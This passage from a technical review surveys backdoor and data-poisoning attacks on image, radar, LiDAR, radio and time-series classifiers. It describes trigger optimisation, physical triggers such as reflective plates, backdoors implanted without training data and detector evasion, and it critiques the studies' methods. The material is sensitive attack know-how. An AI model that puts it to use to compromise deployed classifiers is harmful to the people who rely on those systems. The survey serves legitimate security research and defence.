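| Rewritten loss, Tang and colleagues | Correct | 24 modulations | 1.4% | Above 99% | Control of training and of the receiver |

Zeng, Pan and colleagues blame the high cost of earlier clean-label attacks on their arbitrary triggers. A corner pattern has nothing to do with birds, so a network needs many examples to connect the two. They compute a trigger that already looks like the target class to a model:

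$$\delta^{*}=\arg\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \sum_{x\in D_t}L\big(f_{\mathrm{sur}}(x+\delta),\,t\big)$$

D_t is a set of images from the target class t, and f_sur is a surrogate model. The trigger δ makes the surrogate even more confident that these images belong to t. In training, the trigger changes each pixel by at most 16 out of 255, and the attacker triples its strength at test time.

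The attacker doesn't need images from the victim's other classes. To attack a face recognition system, for example, they could collect pictures of unrelated people from the internet, train a surrogate model on them, then briefly train it further on pictures of the target person. The surrogate also doesn't need to have the same design as the victim's network. Attack success ranged from 82% to 100% across nine pairings of three network designs.

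On CIFAR-10, 25 poisoned images out of 50,000 gave a success rate of 97.4%, while none of the earlier clean-label attacks exceeded 6% with the same number. On a collection of celebrity faces, three images out of 12,454 gave 99.9%. On a harder collection with 200 classes, 50 out of 100,000 gave 85.8%. Clean accuracy barely changed in any of these tests. A smoother trigger, used to evade a detector that looks for fine-grained patterns, required poisoning 0.8% of the training set, sixteen times as much, to reach 90%.

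These numbers would overturn the general finding if the poisoning caused all of the success. But an evasion attack would also use a pattern that pushes images towards the target class, so the trigger might fool even a model trained on clean data. Zeng, Pan and colleagues report a success rate of 0.44% for a clean model on CIFAR-10, but it isn't clear whether those test images carried the trigger. The model misclassified 4.4% of clean images. If these errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, about 0.5% of images from other classes would be assigned to the target class without any trigger. The rate on the 200-class dataset, 0.13%, is also close to ordinary error. Either the trigger has no effect on a clean model, which would be surprising given how they made it, or they measured this rate without the trigger.

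*NARCISSUS* shows that an attacker with correct labels and very little access can succeed, but it is uncertain how much of that success comes from the 25 images. All three collections contain photographs. A similar attack on radio data would need public signals related to the victim's, and several such datasets exist. However, many different networks would have to classify the trigger as one particular modulation or transmitter.

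### Radar and other ranging sensors

There may be no published clean-label backdoor on radar data yet. *Securing Contrastive mmWave-based Human Activity Recognition against Adversarial Label Flipping* (2026) studies the reverse, in which the attacker changes only the labels, for a classifier that recognises human movements with millimetre-wave radar. One attack gives an activity the label of another with a similar trajectory, and a second uses the label of an activity with a different trajectory. The damage depended heavily on which of the two was used. Both attacks aim to lower the model's overall accuracy, so they are availability poisoning and have no trigger.

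An attacker can also plant a backdoor by changing only the labels, at least in classifiers of photographs. In *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks*, the attacker computes a weighted sum of the pixels in one corner of every training image and relabels the images with the highest sums as the target class. After training, slightly changing that corner of a new image raises its sum and triggers the backdoor. This could matter for radar because labels can come from separate records, such as the AIS messages used for FUSAR-Ship. A false AIS message could give an unaltered radar image the wrong label.

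The closest clean-label case on a ranging sensor is *Mirage* (2026), an attack on object detectors that use LiDAR, which measures distances with laser pulses. Earlier backdoor attacks on these detectors relabelled the objects that carried the trigger. In *Mirage*, the attacker can only alter the scene in front of the sensor, and the annotations stay unchanged. This attacker needs no access to the stored data, but the trigger has to remain detectable in the sensor's recording.

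## Do triggers work when they pass through real hardware and real surroundings?

Most of the attacks described so far add the trigger to data that a sensor has already recorded, so the test inputs contain exactly the pattern that the model learned. A physical trigger passes through the air, the sensor and several steps of signal processing before it reaches the model, so it looks slightly different each time.

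In *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World*, Li, Zhai and colleagues (2021) tested whether a backdoor still works when the trigger's position or appearance changes after training. They poisoned CIFAR-10 photographs with a 3-by-3-pixel square in one corner. The attack succeeded every time with the square in its usual place, but less than half the time once they moved it by two or three pixels. Dimming the square also weakened the attack, while brightening it had little effect. They then flipped, shrank and shifted the poisoned images at random during training. The resulting backdoor succeeded 100% of the time on test images shrunk by four pixels and repositioned, compared with less than 2% for the original backdoor. It also worked on a few printed pictures photographed at different distances, where the original failed.

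A physical trigger therefore has to look nearly the same every time, or the training data has to include its variations. The Post-it note in *BadNets* worked on a real stop sign without being deliberately varied in training, perhaps because the training photographs already showed signs at many sizes and angles.

### An aluminium plate and a gesture radar

In *Physical Backdoor Attacks against mmWave-based Human Activity Recognition*, Bi, Singha and colleagues tested a physical trigger on a real radar system that recognises hand gestures. The radar works at 76 to 81 gigahertz (a wavelength of just under 4 millimetres) and turns each gesture into 32 range-angle maps, or frames. A convolutional network extracts features from each frame, and a recurrent network then processes these features in order and classifies the gesture.

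Three people of different heights provided the clean data in a dormitory hallway. They made six gestures: push, pull, left swipe, right swipe, and clockwise and anticlockwise turns. Each person repeated each gesture 40 times at 12 positions (four distances from 0.8 to 2 metres, at three angles), giving 8,640 recordings. The clean classifier got 1,718 of 1,728 test recordings right, or 99.42%.

The attacker is one of several people who supply training data, and knows the design of the victim's system. The attacker can train a surrogate model but has no access to the victim's computer. The trigger is a square of aluminium sheet, 5 or 10 centimetres wide, taped to the attacker's body.

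Bi and colleagues first choose which frames to poison. They use SHAP to compare the surrogate's output with and without each frame's features, and pick the frames that matter most. They then choose where to put the plate. Testing every spot on a real body would take too long, so they simulate the radar. The simulator divides a three-dimensional model of the moving body into small triangles and adds up the echoes from the ones that face the radar. Simulating one gesture takes about 75 seconds. Let H be the ordinary map for a frame, H_p the map with the plate at position p, and F the features that the network extracts. In simplified notation, the best position solves

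$$\max_{p}\ \Big[D\big(F(H_p),F(H)\big)-\beta\,\lVert H_p-H\rVert\Big]$$

D is a distance between two sets of features, and β is a weight. The first term favours positions where the plate changes the features a lot, and the second favours positions where it changes the map only slightly. The best position varies from frame to frame, but the attacker can't move the plate mid-gesture. So they choose the single position closest to the best positions for all the frames, giving more weight to the important frames.

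Finally, the attacker performs the gesture with a real plate, copies the chosen frames into clean recordings of the same gesture, and changes the label. In the main experiments, the plate appears in 8 of the 32 frames in each poisoned recording, but it is present throughout the gesture during the attack.

The attack took place in a classroom. For each gesture, Bi and colleagues made nine recordings with the plate at each of the 12 positions. They used one recording from each position for poisoning and eight for testing, which gives 12 poisoning and 96 test recordings per gesture. The table gives average success rates with eight poisoned frames and an injection rate of 0.4.

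| Position of the plate | Poisoned frames | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Optimised | Optimised | 84% |
| Optimised, under clothing | Optimised | 82% |
| Elsewhere, such as on the leg | Optimised | 66% |
| Optimised | First eight | 57% |
| Elsewhere | First eight | 48% |

The plate worked about as well under clothing, because fabric hardly affects radar at these frequencies. Its size also made little difference.

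The paper does not define the injection rate's denominator. It is most likely the number of training recordings of the gesture under attack. The 6,912 recordings outside the test set include about 1,150 of each gesture, so a rate of 0.4 would mean about 460 poisoned recordings, or 7% of the whole training set. If the denominator were the whole training set, the attacker would need about 2,760 poisoned recordings, more than twice the number of clean recordings of the attacked gesture. Even if only 460 were needed, each of the 12 recordings with the plate would have to supply frames for almost 40 poisoned recordings.

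The attack lowered clean accuracy from 99.42% to about 95% when it turned pushes into pulls, and to about 90% when it turned left swipes into right swipes. Bi and colleagues consider the attack stealthy, but the loss is larger than in most of the radio experiments. The composites may partly explain it, because three quarters of each poisoned recording shows an ordinary push with the label "pull", so the model also learns to confuse ordinary pushes with pulls. If the 4.4-point loss from the push-to-pull attack fell entirely on one of the six gestures, accuracy on that gesture would drop by more than 25 points, which a class-by-class check would reveal.

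Swapping gestures was harder when their motions were dissimilar. Pushes became pulls, and left swipes became right swipes, more than 80% of the time, but pushes became right swipes only a little over 60% of the time and anticlockwise turns a little over 70%. The paper does not explain the difference, but its other measurements narrow down the cause. The classifier got triggered gestures wrong about 90% of the time in the similar pairs and 85% to 90% of the time in the dissimilar ones. The plate therefore disrupted recognition almost equally well in both, and the difficulty was in making the classifier choose the target gesture. A push and a pull pass through the same places in opposite order, so most of their frames look alike. A right swipe passes through different places, so the hand's movement in a triggered push still doesn't match the target label.

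Bi and colleagues also tested seven angles and seven distances, including four angles and three distances not in the training data. The attack succeeded 100% of the time at every angle, but a few attempts failed when the distance changed. They suggest that the change in signal strength caused these failures. In their simulator, an echo's amplitude falls with the square of the distance, so at 2 metres it is only 16% of what it is at 0.8 metres. These tests used their best model, whereas the 84% is an average over 30 training runs. An attacker with one attempt at poisoning should therefore not expect 100%.

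The main weakness of the experiment is that the room changed along with the trigger. The clean training data came from the hallway, while the frames with the plate seem to have come from the same classroom sessions as the test recordings. The model could have learned to associate the target gesture with the classroom, or with the person performing there. Bi and colleagues do not report how the clean model classified gestures with the plate, or how the poisoned model classified classroom gestures without it. The room is unlikely to explain all of the attack's success, because the system filters out stationary background and because moving the plate to a worse position lowered the success rate from 84% to 66% in the same room. But the room could explain much of the 48% success rate that remained with neither optimisation.

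### A painted plate and a laser scanner

The radar attack needed real recordings of the plate for its poisoned data. In *MOBA*, Chaturvedi, Bagwe and colleagues (2026) tried a more difficult approach with LiDAR, using a simulated trigger in training and a real one in the test. They targeted detectors that draw a three-dimensional box around each vehicle. The attacker alters the laser measurements and labels in part of a public dataset so that the detector shrinks or omits the box when the trigger is present.

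The physical trigger was a metal plate of about 20 by 30 centimetres, coated with titanium dioxide paint, disguised as a "Baby on Board" sign and put on a car's rear window. The paint gives the plate a rough white surface that scatters light in all directions, so some of the laser pulse returns to the scanner from any angle. A polished surface acts like a mirror and would return the pulse only when it faced the scanner almost squarely.

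The simulated plate also needs a realistic brightness. The standard formula for rough surfaces requires the angles of the incoming and outgoing light, which the public recordings don't provide, so Chaturvedi and colleagues replaced the angles with their averages. The share of light that returns is then

$$R=\frac{\rho}{\pi}\left(A+\frac{4B}{3\pi}\right)$$

Here ρ is the material's diffuse reflectance, and A and B depend on its roughness. The values given for titanium dioxide produce an R of about 0.26. The simulation also thins out the points with distance, as happens in real scans, so a plate twice as far away gets half as many points in each direction.

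The researchers trained the detectors on a public driving dataset, with 15% of the training samples poisoned, and tested them on their own recordings of a car with the real plate. The attack's success rate ranged from 90.2% to 95.9% across four detectors, one of which also used a camera. Earlier physical attacks reached 34% to 63% with a plate of the same design. When 5% of the training samples were poisoned, the success rate fell to 70% on one detector and 65% on another.

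The material made a large difference. Titanium dioxide gave 95.9%, copper 78.4%, paper versions 46% to 51%, and aluminium 37.3%. Aluminium had worked well for the gesture radar, so a good reflector for one sensor can be a poor trigger for another. The score that Chaturvedi and colleagues used to choose a material correctly ranked titanium dioxide first but was a poor guide to the rest, placing aluminium second, slightly ahead of copper.

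The simulated brightness mattered less than the paper suggests. Its formula gives the same value at every angle, so each material has a fixed brightness. The attack succeeded 79.6% of the time with a fixed value of 0.5 instead, and 91.8% of the time with random values, nearly as often as with the formula. The result with random values fits the finding on photographs that random variation in training makes a backdoor more tolerant.

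An extended version of the paper, *MOBA* (2025), adds tests by angle and distance. The attack succeeded 91.7% of the time from the left, 88.9% from straight behind and 96.4% from the right. By distance, it succeeded 100% of the time at close range, 80% at medium range and 100% at long range. Without thinning the points, the rates by distance fell to 69%, 30% and 69%.

These percentages are probably based on very few recordings. Chaturvedi and colleagues collected about 500, but the rates for the three angles match 11 of 12, 8 of 9 and 27 of 28. These add up to 46 of 49, or 93.9%, which is the overall result for one of the detectors. Several other results also match whole numbers of recordings out of 49. If each test used 49 recordings, the trigger failed once at each angle, and the results for the brightness formula and random values differ by only two recordings. The large gaps between materials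 are more reliable. The paper does not report how a clean detector responds to the plate.

### Controlling a radar return

The two plates only had to produce a recognisable signal. Producing a precise change in a radar image is harder, as evasion attacks on SAR classifiers show.

These attacks often use corner reflectors, each made of three metal plates joined at right angles like the inside corner of a box. A corner reflector sends radar waves back towards their source, but only over about 90 degrees. *SAIPAS* (Lemeire, Law and colleagues, 2025) simulated 30-centimetre reflectors on and around the military vehicles in MSTAR. Its model adds up 15 paths a wave can take inside each reflector: three with one bounce, six with two and six with three. The attacker knows the classifier and the radar's specifications, but not the direction the radar waves will come from.

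When Lemeire and colleagues optimised the positions and tilts of four reflectors facing four different directions, the classifier misidentified 69.1% of the images it had previously classified correctly. The rate was 7.4% when they kept the four directions 90 degrees apart but chose everything else at random. With optimised reflectors, it was 40.7% for three and 82.2% for eight. A bright spot near a vehicle therefore rarely fools a clean classifier unless its position and strength are right. The 7.4% rate would be a useful baseline for a backdoor experiment with arbitrary reflectors.

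The surface of the reflector can matter as much as its position. *A Survey of Adversarial Attacks on SAR Target Recognition* (Ruan, Cui and colleagues, 2024) reports a test in which adding a corner reflector changed a classifier's answer 12.2% of the time. Adjusting how the reflector scattered radar waves raised this to 72.2%, and adjusting its surface roughness raised it to 85.6%. An attacker would have to build a reflector with the calculated roughness, place it correctly and keep it clean.

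Nobody has yet physically demonstrated a backdoor trigger against SAR recognition. Ruan and colleagues describe earlier attacks that model scattering only in the finished image as "pseudo-physical", and Lemeire and colleagues write that no attack on SAR recognition has been physically demonstrated. Both papers discuss evasion, but a backdoor trigger that depends on a precise pattern of pixels is just as hard to produce physically.

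Programmable hardware gives the attacker more control, though not complete control. In *Spoofing Wireless Sensing with Metasurface-based Physical Deepfakes* (Kortz, Natarajkumar and colleagues, 2026), the attacker uses a metasurface, a panel of small reflectors that can each switch between two phases. The panel imitates the radio reflections of a moving person, so that a Wi-Fi sensing system detects an activity that isn't happening. This is spoofing without poisoning, since the classifier was trained only on genuine recordings. In one test where the attacker had no direct access to the victim's measurements, the classifier recognised the intended activity in 58% of the fakes, compared with 20% by chance. Spoofing became harder with more measurement noise and with more channel values to reproduce at once.

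### Distortion from an overdriven amplifier

Salmi and Bogucka propose a physical trigger for radio signals, but they tested it only in simulation. Their trigger relies on clipping in the transmitter's power amplifier. The simulated amplifier passes samples below a certain amplitude A unchanged and cuts stronger ones down to A. The attacker finds samples with an amplitude between 0.9A and A and raises them just above A, so the amplifier outputs them at exactly A. The trigger is the resulting change in the amplifier's output.

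The formula for the push, as written, adds a positive real number to a complex sample. This would lower the amplitude of a sample with a negative I component instead of raising it. The method works as described only if the attacker pushes each sample directly away from the centre of the I/Q plane.

Using the backdoor takes more work, because the signal the attacker wants to disguise comes from someone else's transmitter. The attacker trains a network to imitate the amplifier, uses it to estimate the trigger, and transmits that estimate at the same time as the legitimate signal, so that the two add up at the receiver.

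With 5% of the symbols poisoned, the attack succeeded about 95% of the time at a signal-to-noise ratio of 8 decibels, and more than 92% of the time from −8 to 10 decibels. The poisoned model's accuracy on clean inputs stayed within about 2% of the clean model's. The trigger also got past three standard defences in the simulation.

The attack still changes labels. The simulated classifier labels each sample of a symbol separately, and the attacker gives the target label to all samples near or above the amplifier's limit in the poisoned symbols. Salmi and Bogucka argue that a physical trigger is more practical because an attacker may be unable to access a protected dataset, but someone still has to add the false labels to it.

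The steady success rate under noise is also hard to explain. In an OFDM signal with the paper's settings, only about 6% of the samples, or about 10 of the 160 in a symbol, should have amplitudes between 0.9A and A. The total energy of the change from raising them to A is only about 7% of the energy of one average sample. At a signal-to-noise ratio of −8 decibels, the noise in every sample has about six times the energy of the signal. Even an ideal detector given the exact trigger could tell a triggered symbol from the same symbol without the trigger only about 53% of the time, while guessing would be right 50% of the time. Either the simulated trigger was much stronger than the equations imply, or the classifier was already assigning most noisy signals to the target class. But that bias would also have helped the rotation and random-vector triggers, which Salmi and Bogucka tested with the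 same share of poisoned symbols, and their success rates fell below 80% and 70% at low signal-to-noise ratios.

The simulation also makes the attack easier than it would be in practice. The paper's equations add the trigger to the legitimate signal after that signal has passed through the channel, so the trigger doesn't fade or arrive late. A real attacker would have to match the legitimate transmitter's timing to within a sample and allow for an unknown phase.

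In their companion paper, Salmi and Bogucka use SHAP to place the trigger and model transmission more realistically. The attacker adds the trigger before transmission, so the trigger and the signal pass together through a simulated amplifier, three fading paths and a random phase shift. Before designing the trigger, they rotate each window of samples to a common phase, because phase offsets from modulation or preprocessing could mislead SHAP, and they rotate it back afterwards. This should also help the trigger survive the random shift, since the trigger keeps a fixed phase relative to the samples around it and the shift rotates both together. The attack succeeds roughly 69% to 80% of the time against a convolutional network. These rates may be a better guide to what survives transmission than the 95% for the amplifier trigger, although the two simulations differ in other ways. This attack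 also relabels the poisoned samples.

### Hardware and simulation compared

Of the four backdoor studies in the table, only two put a trigger in front of a real sensor, and neither sensor was a radio receiver.

| Study | Sensor | Trigger in training | Trigger in the test | Success by angle and distance | Success by noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bi and colleagues | Real radar | Real plate, copied into clean recordings | Real plate | 100% at all angles, a few failures by distance (best model) | Not tested |
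| Chaturvedi and colleagues | Real LiDAR, one detector with a camera | Simulated plate | Real plate | 89% to 96% by angle, 80% to 100% by distance | Not tested |
| Salmi and Bogucka, amplifier | Simulated radio | Simulated distortion | Simulated distortion | Not tested | Above 92% from −8 to 10 dB |
| Salmi and Bogucka, SHAP | Simulated radio | Simulated, before transmission | Simulated, before transmission | Not tested | 68.7% at −16 dB, 80.3% at 16 dB |

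The hardware results support only the claim that a strong, simple reflector can trigger a backdoor from angles and distances similar to those in the training data. For the radar, this means within 30 degrees of straight ahead and no more than 2 metres away. Both studies used favourable conditions, with a person or a car close to the sensor and nothing else hiding or imitating the trigger.

For radio, the closest hardware evidence comes from an evasion attack. *Real-time Over-the-air Adversarial Perturbations for Digital Communications using Deep Neural Networks* (2022) reports sending clean and altered signals between real radios up to 16 feet (about 5 metres) apart, including a test without a direct line of sight. The received signal weakened by 11.8 decibels over that range, but the classifier's accuracy changed by less than 1% for both kinds of signal. Small alterations can therefore survive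 a short indoor link. The alteration was already part of the transmitted signal, as it is for the SHAP-placed trigger, so the result provides little evidence about an amplifier trigger that has to arrive from a second transmitter synchronised with the first.

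## What has been shown on other sensor time series?

Radio signals and the gesture radar's frame sequences are time series, but most backdoor research on time series uses slower measurements, such as heartbeats, household power use or wrist acceleration. Some of this data is closer in form to a track, which records an object's position and speed over time.

### Fewer values to hide in

In *Backdoor Attacks on Time Series*, Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2022) argue that time series are harder to attack than photographs because each sample contains fewer numbers. One heartbeat in the ECG5000 dataset has 140 values, while a 128-by-128-pixel radar image has 16,384. To see why this could matter, suppose an attacker adds or subtracts ε at each of n values, and each value varies independently with a standard deviation of σ. The best possible test for the trigger then separates triggered samples from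 clean ones by

$$\frac{\varepsilon\sqrt{n}}{\sigma}$$

standard deviations. With 140 values instead of 16,384, the changes have to be about eleven times larger to stand out equally well to a classifier. Neighbouring values in a real series are correlated, so this is only a rough guide.

Larger changes are also easier for people to see. *Towards Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks for Time Series Classification with Local Perturbations* (2025), a paper on evasion attacks, notes that people easily spot changes in a plotted curve. A fixed shape that recurs in many series would be especially easy to notice.

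### A trigger fitted to each series

The attack that Jiang and colleagues propose, TSBA, trains two networks together. A generator g reads a series x and produces a trigger of the same length, which may change each value by at most 10% of the series' range. A classifier f learns the intended task and the backdoor. The classifier first trains on clean data for 20 passes, so that the generator has something useful to learn from. After that, the two networks take turns. The generator learns to make the classifier choose the target class t:

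$$\min_{g}\sum_{x\in D_p}L\big(f(x+g(x)),t\big)$$

D_p is a random 10% of the training set. The classifier then trains as in the basic attack, on the clean series and the newly triggered copies. The jointly optimised radio trigger works similarly, but is the same for every signal. Jiang and colleagues describe their method as a generative adversarial network, but their training procedure has no second network to check whether a series looks real, so only the 10% limit keeps the trigger small.

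The experiments covered two kinds of attacker. One trains the classifier and gives it to the victim. The other only contributes triggered series with false labels, and the victim trains a new classifier. The experiments used 13 datasets, eight of them from the UCR archive (a standard collection of time-series datasets), and three network designs. The table gives averages over all 39 combinations of dataset and design.

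| Attack | Size of the change | Average attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed pattern at the start | 5% of the values, set to the highest or lowest value | 52% |
| Fixed power-line hum | 10% of the range, along the whole series | 74% |
| TSBA, victim trains | At most 10% of the range | 82% |
| TSBA, attacker trains | At most 10% of the range, 2.1% on average | 99% |

When the victim does the training, the fitted trigger beats the hum by only eight percentage points, and on one dataset it did slightly worse than the hum with two of the three networks. Its main advantage is its small size. The fitted trigger lowered clean accuracy by about five percentage points when the victim did the training, compared with about two and a half when the attacker did.

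Across all 13 datasets, a single generator trained on ten of them had a success rate less than four percentage points below that of generators trained for each dataset, so an attacker may not need a new generator for every kind of sensor.

Jiang and colleagues do not report how often their triggers fool a clean model. Their clean classifiers were only 50% to 75% accurate on Wine and KickvsPunch, which have two classes each. If the errors were evenly spread between the classes, a quarter to a half of the series from the non-target class would receive the target label without any trigger.

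### Do fixed triggers fail on short series?

In Jiang and colleagues' experiments, the fixed pattern's success rate did not rise with the number of values per series. It was 47% on ElectricDevices, which has 96 values per series, and 46% on Haptics, which has 1,092. These results conflict with their explanation that fixed patterns hardly work on time series because the series have so few values.

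A later test on ElectricDevices contradicts the conclusion more directly. In *Revisiting Backdoor Attacks on Time Series Classification in the Frequency Domain*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) replaced 15 consecutive values with random noise. This trigger succeeded about 98% of the time against four of five networks, but only 39% against the fifth. It changed three times as many values as the earlier pattern, and the researchers poisoned half of the training data instead of a tenth. A fixed trigger can therefore work on a short series if it is large enough and appears often enough in training. A series being short is a better reason to expect triggers to be visible than to expect them to fail.

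Huang and colleagues argue instead that triggers are weak when they change frequencies the model mostly ignores. To measure the model's sensitivity to a frequency, they add a weak wave of that frequency to every series and record how much the model's loss rises. Repeating this for each frequency gives a sensitivity profile S, which they call a heatmap. Recurrent networks reacted most to low-frequency waves, and convolutional networks to higher-frequency ones.

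Their attack, FreqBack, designs a trigger p as a set of frequencies. With F⁻¹ for the inverse Fourier transform, which turns frequencies back into a series, the attacker solves

$$\min_{p}\ L\big(f(x+F^{-1}(p)),t\big)+\alpha\lVert S-p\rVert^{2}+\beta\big(\lVert p\rVert^{2}+\lVert F^{-1}(p)\rVert^{2}\big)$$

The first term makes the model predict the target class, the second matches the trigger to the sensitive frequencies, and the third keeps the trigger small. The attacker then trains the model on the triggered series and repeats the process for three rounds in total.

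This attacker can choose a different target for each input. When each series had a randomly chosen wrong class as its target, FreqBack succeeded 91% to 99% of the time on the five main datasets, averaged over five networks, and clean accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. TSBA did badly in the same test because its generator is not given the target class. On UWave, a dataset of hand gestures with eight classes, it succeeded 12% of the time, about what random guessing among the seven wrong classes would give. With a single target class, TSBA succeeded 90% to 99.5% of the time, which broadly confirms the earlier results for an attacker who controls training.

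The heatmap contributes little to FreqBack's success. When Huang and colleagues removed the term containing S, the success rate changed by less than three percentage points on each of seven datasets and rose slightly on three of them. Most of FreqBack's advantage over other attacks must come from the rest of the procedure. One likely reason is that the attacker uses the backdoored model to compute a new trigger for every test series. Evasion attacks work the same way, and the main results do not include a test of the procedure on a clean model.

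### Planting a backdoor without the training data

Both TSBA and FreqBack need training data for the victim's task. *TrojanTime* (Dong, Sun and colleagues, 2025) considers an attacker who finds a trained classifier in a repository and can change its weights, but knows nothing about its training data.

The attack has two steps:

1. The attacker takes any unrelated time-series dataset and stretches or shortens the series to fit the model. For each series and each class, the attacker runs an evasion attack until the model gives that class as its answer. The result is a pseudo-dataset that covers every class the model knows, even though the series may look nothing like the original data.
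2. The attacker adds a trigger to copies of these series and continues training the model on both versions.

With f for the original model, f′ for the altered one and x̃ for a series with the trigger, the second step minimises

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert f'(x_i)-f(x_i)\rVert^{2}+\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}L\big(f'(\tilde{x}_i),t\big)$$

The first sum preserves clean accuracy by keeping the model's scores for every class close to the original scores, much as the attack on RF fingerprinting encoders preserves clean representations. Dong and colleagues also freeze the batch normalisation layers, which rescale signals inside the network using averages from the original training data. If these layers adapted to the pseudo-dataset, the model would become less accurate on real inputs.

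Dong and colleagues tested four networks on eight UCR datasets. With a fixed trigger, the attack succeeded 86.3% of the time on average, and clean accuracy fell from 81.8% to 73.9%. A random trigger pattern succeeded slightly more often but lowered clean accuracy to 67.0%. Power-line hum as the trigger gave a lower success rate and lower clean accuracy.

These averages include models that the attack broke. On TwoPatterns, which has four classes, one network's clean accuracy fell from 100% to 25.9% while its attack success rate reached 100%. A model that gave every series the same label would get similar scores. Nine of the 32 fixed-trigger results fit this pattern, including all four on Earthquakes, where labelling everything as the larger class gives 74.8% accuracy. In the other 23, the attack succeeded 81% of the time on average, and clean accuracy fell only from 83.9% to 81.2%. The method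 therefore often plants a usable backdoor, but an attacker without real data could not easily tell whether the altered model still worked.

Small test sets, such as Coffee's 28 series, add to the uncertainty. One network kept 100% clean accuracy on Coffee in the main results but scored 46.4% in the comparison of the method's components, apparently with the same trigger and settings. In that comparison, letting the batch normalisation layers adapt cut the attack's success rate against one network on ECG5000 from 100% to 19.6%. Removing the first sum cut another network's clean accuracy on ECG5000 from 93.6% to 61.4%.

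### Attacking a forecast

A forecasting model predicts the next values of a series instead of choosing a class. It needs no separate labels because the values that come next in the recording are the correct answers. To plant a backdoor, an attacker inserts a trigger into the recorded series, followed by a chosen shape. A model trained on this series learns to predict that shape whenever the trigger appears.

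Obioma, Sun and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Target Betrays the Trigger* that a short alteration to a time series affects many training examples because forecasters train on overlapping windows, each starting one step after the last. If the model reads L steps and predicts H, altering k consecutive steps affects L + H + k − 1 windows. With 12 steps in and 12 out, altering eight steps affects 31 windows.

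BackTime (Lin et al., 2024) was the first backdoor attack on multivariate forecasting, which predicts several related series together. It uses a graph neural network, which models the relationships between the series, to generate a different trigger for each poisoned moment. In tests by Obioma and colleagues on traffic, weather and electricity data, the average success rate was 64 percentage points higher with the trigger than without it. This comparison is a useful check that many of the classification experiments leave out.

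BackTime forecasts cover at most 12 steps. Xiang, Yang and colleagues (2025) extended the range to 720 in *BadTime*, but their attacker controls the victim's training. The attack makes four choices before training begins:

- It poisons a mixture of windows. In some, the real future already resembles the target shape, which makes the trigger easy to learn. In the others the future looks very different, so the model has to rely on the trigger.
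- It puts the trigger in the variables with the most influence on the one under attack, as estimated by a graph attention network.
- It places the trigger where past values of those variables correlate best with later values of the target variable. Temperature, for example, can affect electricity demand several hours later.
- It starts from a piece of real data that preceded something like the target shape.

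Training then alternates between updating the model and updating the trigger, as in the radio attack. The loss on the target variable has its own weight, because otherwise the few altered values would have little effect on a loss averaged over hundreds of steps.

Xiang and colleagues tested seven datasets and six networks, usually with 96-step forecasts. They measured the average distance between the forecast and the attacker's altered version of the future, so a lower score means a stronger attack. Clean models with no trigger scored 0.725 on average, BackTime 0.673 and BadTime 0.288. BackTime barely worked on these longer forecasts, so it is a weak baseline. At 720 steps, BadTime reduced the distance from 0.960 to 0.505, but the target shape covered only the first 396 steps, and the score also includes ordinary forecasting errors on the rest. Forecasting errors on clean inputs rose by less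 than 1% on average across the main tests.

Newer attacks change when and where the trigger acts. *Beyond Immediate Activation* (2026) uses the trigger to set when the target shape appears, so the shape can appear after a delay. Obioma and colleagues also tested DEBA-MTS, which uses a fixed trigger in selected variables, and IFBA, which generates triggers from the surrounding data. *TimeGuard* (2026), a paper on defences, adapts FreqBack to forecasting by learning one trigger for all inputs.

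### Correct labels and unaltered futures

TSBA, TrojanTime and FreqBack all train on false labels, and no clean-label version of any of them seems to have been published. In forecasting, the nearest equivalent to a clean-label attack would be one that adds a trigger but leaves the values that follow it unchanged.

Obioma and colleagues prove that such an attack cannot work in one idealised case. Let Y₀ be the real future, Δ the attacker's change to it, and X a history that contains the trigger. A forecaster that perfectly minimises squared error satisfies

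$$f^{*}(X)-\mathbb{E}[Y_0\mid X]=\mathbb{E}[\Delta\mid X]$$

The left side is how far the trigger moves the forecast from the natural continuation, and the right side is the average change the attacker made to the training data. If the attacker changes no future values, both sides are zero.

However, the proof has a gap because it takes the natural continuation from the poisoned training set. If every trigger in that set preceded a real rise, a rise would count as natural, and the model could still learn to predict one from the trigger. This attack would be the forecasting version of adding a trigger only to correctly labelled samples of the target class. It would probably have the same weakness, since the rest of the history may already predict the rise and the model may not learn to rely on the trigger.

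When an attack does alter future values, a defender can search for the target shape it repeats. Obioma and colleagues cut BackTime's average effect from 64 percentage points to about one by finding such shapes and replacing them before training. Their method needs most channels to be clean and the clean channels to predict the altered ones well. Neighbouring traffic sensors often predict each other well, but a single track with only a few measurements per step has fewer channels to compare.

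### Which datasets resemble a track?

A track usually has several channels, such as height and speed, and its length depends on how long the sensor can detect the object. The table compares some of the classification datasets against this description.

| Dataset | What it contains | Steps | Channels | Training series | Similarity to a track |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UWave | Hand gestures, from an accelerometer | 315 | 3 | 200 or 352 | Movement along three axes |
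| Epilepsy | Four activities, from an accelerometer | 206 | 3 | 220 | Movement along three axes |
| RacketSports | Racket strokes, from a smartwatch | 30 | 6 | 242 | Movement, but very short |
| NetFlow | Network traffic | 50 to 997 | 4 | 803 | Varying length, but no movement |
| Earthquakes | Readings from a sensor | 512 | 1 | 322 | Hard to classify, but only one channel |
| ECG5000 | Single heartbeats | 140 | 1 | 500 | Little |
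| BirdChicken | Series derived from images | 512 | 1 | 20 | None |
| Wine | Spectra | 234 | 1 | 57 | None |

The training-set sizes come from Jiang and colleagues or Huang and colleagues, who split UWave differently. BirdChicken, Wine and Coffee are small laboratory collections, so one or two test series can change a success rate by several percentage points. The forecasting datasets are much longer and have many channels, but they mostly describe systems with daily cycles, which moving objects don't have.

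UWave, Epilepsy and RacketSports are the closest matches, but their sensors move with the person, whereas a radar or infrared sensor measures from a distance, can miss detections and gets noisier measurements of faraway objects. UWave was the hardest of the 13 datasets for TSBA when the victim trained the model, with an average success rate of 73%. FreqBack reached 91% on UWave with random targets and 97% with a single target, but the attacker poisoned half the training data and controlled training. These experiments all used digital triggers. Neither Jiang and colleagues nor Dong and colleagues report testing their triggers with missing measurements or with more noise than in training.

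## Do standard defences detect backdoors in signal classifiers?

Researchers who publish a backdoor attack on signal classifiers often test a few defences against it and usually report that the defences fail. Most of these defences come from research on photographs, and each relies on a property that triggers in photographs tend to have. The defences may fail because radio triggers lack that property, or because the tests are unfair.

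### How the four common defences work

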